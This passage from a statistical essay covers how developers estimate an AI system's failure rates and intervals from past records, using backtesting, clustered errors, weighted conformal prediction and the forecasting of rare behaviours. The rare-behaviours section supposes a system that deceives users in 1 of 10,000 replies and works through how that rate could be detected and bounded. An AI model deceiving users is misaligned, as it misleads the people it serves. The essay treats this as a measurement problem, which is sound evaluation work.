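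The same problem affects a developer with 200,000 records from eight releases. The records may cover thousands of tasks, but they contain at most eight examples of how well an estimate carries over to a new release. Suppose one bad release coincided with a feature that attracted long prompts. Tuning the distance on these records could then give prompt length a large weight, even though a fault in that release caused the poor results.

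The number of regimes may differ from the number of releases. Two releases may behave almost identically, and *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that a deployed agent's performance also changed between recorded releases. In the same deployment, changes in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement. A developer should therefore record the reviewer as well as the version, because a switch to a stricter reviewer may otherwise be mistaken for a new regime.

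Public data do not contain many more cases. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of new models from older ones, they had 23 older models for DeepSeek-R1 and 34 for GPT-4.1.

With so few cases, trying many settings almost guarantees that one will look good. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) recounts a warning by Bailey and colleagues that the best of $N$ worthless strategies will typically score as high as the expected maximum of $N$ random draws. For 40 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, that maximum is about 2.2. Suppose a setting's advantage over the baseline has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point across releases. Over eight releases, its average advantage has a standard error of $1/\sqrt 8 \approx 0.35$ points, so the best of 40 such settings would appear to reduce the error by about 0.76 points. Similar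 bandwidths give similar results, so the apparent gain would be smaller in practice, but it would not disappear.

Bailey and colleagues also devised a check for this, called the probability of backtest overfitting. As *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes it, the analyst divides the history into 16 blocks and considers all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. For each choice, the analyst finds the strategy that did best on the chosen blocks and ranks it against the others on the remaining eight. The probability of overfitting is the share of choices in which that strategy ranks at or below the median on the remaining blocks. If tuning has no predictive value, that share is about one half.

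A developer can use the same check on kernel settings, but each block should contain a whole regime so that near-identical weeks don't end up in both halves. Four regimes allow only six splits, which are too few to support a strong conclusion. The check also mixes past and future data, so it tests the tuning but cannot replace the backtest.

Significance tests should count regimes too. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* made forecasts from 36 starting dates across only nine data series, so its main test treats them as nine results. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then $2/2^9 \approx 0.004$, when one method wins all nine. With five regimes it is $2/2^5 \approx 0.06$, so even a perfect record would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold.

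It is safest to tune one or two settings at most and hold back the latest releases for the final test. Schmitt (2026) did something similar with US share prices in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*. He chose the settings of a similarity method on data from 2011 to early 2018, tested the method on data up to the end of 2024, and used the same settings for 16 further portfolios.

### Records from the same user or week

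Records from one user tend to succeed or fail together, because the user keeps bringing the same kind of problem. If each user contributes $m$ records and the outcomes of any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of a plain average is larger than for independent records by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

In the running example, suppose the 100 old agent tasks came from ten users with ten tasks each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The factor is then 1.9. It applies to the largest part of the variance, and raises the standard error of the weighted estimate from 1.27 to 1.71 points.

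Similarity weights can make this worse by giving the most weight to a few unusual tasks, which may all come from the same few users. A developer can allow for this by adding up the weighted errors within each user before squaring them. With weights that add up to 1 and $c$ running over users,

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat R)\approx\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}w_i\,\big(y_i-\hat m(x_i)\big)\Big)^2.$$

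If a user's errors tend to have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling. The formula needs many users, so the result would be rough with only ten.

Records from the same week can also share an error, because a faulty tool or an outage can affect everyone at once. Suppose such events move the weekly failure rate up or down by 1 point. If the weights are spread evenly over 26 weeks, this adds an error of 0.2 points. If they concentrate on four weeks that resemble the present, it adds 0.5 points, however many records those weeks contain. The coming week will also have its own unpredictable event, which adds an error of 1 point to a forecast of that week. In the four-week case, combining the errors of 0.5 and 1 point with the original standard error of 1.27 gives a typical forecast error of 1.7 points.

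### An interval for one outcome

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put an interval around a prediction without assuming a particular distribution of errors. Suppose a developer wants to predict how many minutes of human correction a task will need. A model fitted on separate data predicts $\hat\mu(x)$ for task $x$, and its error on old record $i$ is $R_i=|y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)|$. The ordinary 90 per cent interval is $\hat\mu(x)$ plus or minus roughly the 90th percentile of those errors. This interval contains the new outcome at least 90 per cent of the time if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

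A shift in task mix breaks that condition. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the old errors with the density ratio $r(x)=p(x)/q(x)$. The error of record $i$ gets the share

$$\frac{r(x_i)}{\sum_j r(x_j)+r(x)},$$

and the remaining share, $r(x)/(\sum_j r(x_j)+r(x))$, goes to an infinitely large error. This remainder allows for the possibility that the new case is worse than anything in the records. When the new case is of a kind that the records barely cover, the remainder can exceed 10 per cent, and the 90 per cent interval becomes infinite.

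The test of the method used measurements of aircraft-wing noise, sampled unevenly to create a shift. The unweighted 90 per cent intervals contained the outcome 82.2 per cent of the time. Weighting by the true density ratios raised coverage to 90.8 per cent, and weighting by estimated ratios raised it to 91.0 per cent. Weighted coverage varied more between trials than coverage without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

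The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over possible sets of old records, but a developer has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for a given set. In one of its examples, a rare kind of case has become about 21 times as common. Any bound that scales with the largest density ratio is then as loose as if the whole set of records were about 21 times smaller.

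### Coverage when behaviour may have changed

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the assumption that behaviour has stayed constant. The developer fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each record in advance, according to how far it can be trusted. If the records are independent, coverage falls short of its target by at most

$$2\sum_i\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_i,P_{\text{now}}),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

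Here $P_i$ is the distribution that produced record $i$, and $P_{\text{now}}$ is the current distribution. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Records from very different conditions loosen the bound only slightly if their weights are small. A sharper version of the bound compares only the prediction errors, so a change in the tasks doesn't loosen it if the errors don't change.

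Suppose each record has 99 per cent of the weight of the next newer one. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per record, the loss of coverage is at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the loss could be as much as 37 points once 100 new records have arrived, and as much as 5 points once 300 have arrived.

The old records and present tasks are not enough to compute this bound, because $P_{\text{now}}$ includes present outcomes that nobody has graded. In the running example, the distance for agent tasks after the update is 0.07, and the bound allows a loss of up to 14 points. Without the update, the distance is zero.

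Schmitt derives a similar bound for weights that combine age and similarity, and describes the bound's terms as computable up to constants. However, those constants measure how fast the distribution of errors changes with distance and with time, which the developer doesn't know.

In one test of similarity weights under a real shift, Barber and colleagues predicted how county votes changed in the 2020 US presidential election, using counties in the Eastern time zone as the records and the rest of the country as the new cases. Each record's weight depended on how closely its 2016 demographics matched those of the new county. Weighting the records this way raised coverage from 74 to 82 per cent, and also using the weights to fit the prediction model raised it to 84 per cent. The target was 90 per cent, so the weights removed a little over half of the shortfall at best.

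### Kernel versions and what they add

The case for similarity over age is that a heatwave may resemble one from two years ago more than the weather of two days ago, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) puts it. Several recent methods therefore use kernels to set the conformal weights:

- *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) estimates the weights from the data. Its guarantee depends on how close they come to ideal weights, which nobody can observe.
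- *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives more weight to past errors from similar operating conditions.
- *KMM-CP* (2026) uses kernel mean matching, and still assumes constant behaviour and overlap.

Tests that compare similarity weights with weights based on age alone are less encouraging. Schmitt's method sets a limit that daily losses should exceed on 1 per cent of days, or 17 to 18 of the 1,751 days in the test. With the simplest forecasting model, losses exceeded the limit on 15 days under age weights and on 11 when he added similarity. Across three forecasting models and two target levels, adding similarity moved the overall rate further from its target in five of six cases, usually by making the limit too cautious. Schmitt reports better results in turbulent periods for models that adapt slowly. But the overall comparison can depend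 on a difference of four days in nearly seven years, so it is weak evidence either way.

The study of spectral weights also found that weighting by age did at least as well as weighting by similarity on its nine real series. In its simulations, similarity weights reduced the unevenness of coverage between regimes by 75 per cent when the features came from a separate variable, but by only 17 to 19 per cent when they came from the outcomes themselves. This is another reason to describe a period by its tasks, tools and calendar instead of its recent failures.

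### From one outcome to a rate

A prediction set for a single outcome can be valid and still give almost no information about the failure rate. If a system fails 5.5 per cent of the time, predicting "success" for every task is right 94.5 per cent of the time. The set containing only "success" is therefore a valid 90 per cent prediction set for a random task, but it would also be valid if the failure rate were 2 or 8 per cent.

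An interval for the rate can start from the standard error, which in the running example gives the weighted estimate of 5.5 per cent a 95 per cent interval of about 3.0 to 8.0 per cent. Allowing for the ten users widens it to between 2.1 and 8.9 per cent. If each type's failure rate may also have moved by up to 2 percentage points since the records were made, the interval runs from near zero to almost 11 per cent.

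The conformal method also works when each case is a whole period, so the backtest gives another way to compute an interval. The error $R_t$ is then the gap between the estimate for period $t$ and the rate in the grades revealed later. Under the same conditions as before, the interval covers the observed rate in a similar sample from the coming period.

This takes more periods than most developers have. If a perfectly matching period has a weight of 1 and the others have less, the 90 per cent interval is finite only when the weights of the past periods add up to at least 9, and the 95 per cent interval only when they add up to at least 19. In the earlier example of a failure rate that alternates monthly, a year contains six matching months. Those six months alone can give a finite 80 per cent interval but not a 90 per cent one, even with thousands of records in each.

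### Rare behaviours

Suppose a system deceives users in 1 of every 10,000 replies, and the weighted records have an effective sample size of 20,000. If the developer sees two cases, the expected number, the standard 95 per cent Poisson interval for the count runs from 0.24 to 7.2. The rate could be from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800, a thirtyfold range.

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the effective sample size is 20,000, the developer would see no cases about 14 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate would then be 3 divided by 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. An alarm raised only at six or more cases, which keeps false alarms below 5 per cent, would catch a doubling of the true rate about one time in five. Reducing the standard error to 20 per cent of the rate takes about 25 cases, or an effective sample size of 250,000.

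Uneven weights make these figures too optimistic when the behaviour is concentrated in heavily weighted tasks. Suppose none of the 1,000 records in the running example shows a certain behaviour. Kish's value of 459 gives an upper limit of $3/459$, or 0.65 per cent. But if the behaviour occurs only on agent tasks, which have 100 records and make up 40 per cent of present use, the limit is $0.4\times 3/100$, or 1.2 per cent.

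When the developer can still run the system, repeated sampling gives more information than a single yes-or-no outcome for each task. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) works with the probability that each query produces the behaviour, and forecasts how high that probability will be for the riskiest queries in a larger set. One of its measures is the chance that at least one of $n$ replies shows the behaviour. If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing it, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 20,000 independent replies will. Repeated sampling measures the system's current behaviour rather than its past behaviour, but it still needs queries that resemble present use.

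### When to report no estimate

A developer should not publish a single figure for the behaviour rate in any of these situations:

- A material share of present tasks has no close match in the records.
- The system, its tools or its instructions have changed in a way that could affect the behaviour, and nobody has graded new cases. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) likewise argues that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence after a material change, although task definitions and scoring procedures can often stay in use.
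- The interval includes both rates that the developer would accept and rates that would stop a release.
- Only a few cases of the behaviour, or a few users, account for most of the estimate.

If the weighted estimate has not beaten a recent average in the backtest, the developer should report the recent average instead.

Some methods switch to simpler weights when they have too little data. Schmitt drops the similarity kernel when the effective sample size is too small, and one version of the spectral method returns to equal weights if no bandwidth gives an effective size of 20. This may be reasonable for an interval that has to be produced every day, but it could mislead badly for a failure rate. In the running example, switching to equal weights would change the estimate from 5.5 to 2.5 per cent without any change in the system. A floor of 20 records is also far too low, because 20 records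 would contain only one failure on average at a failure rate of 5 per cent.

A developer that withholds the headline figure can still publish the number of cases, the weights, the interval and the reason for not giving an estimate. As *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out, sparse evidence shows only that a broad claim about a system lacks support, not that the system is unreliable.
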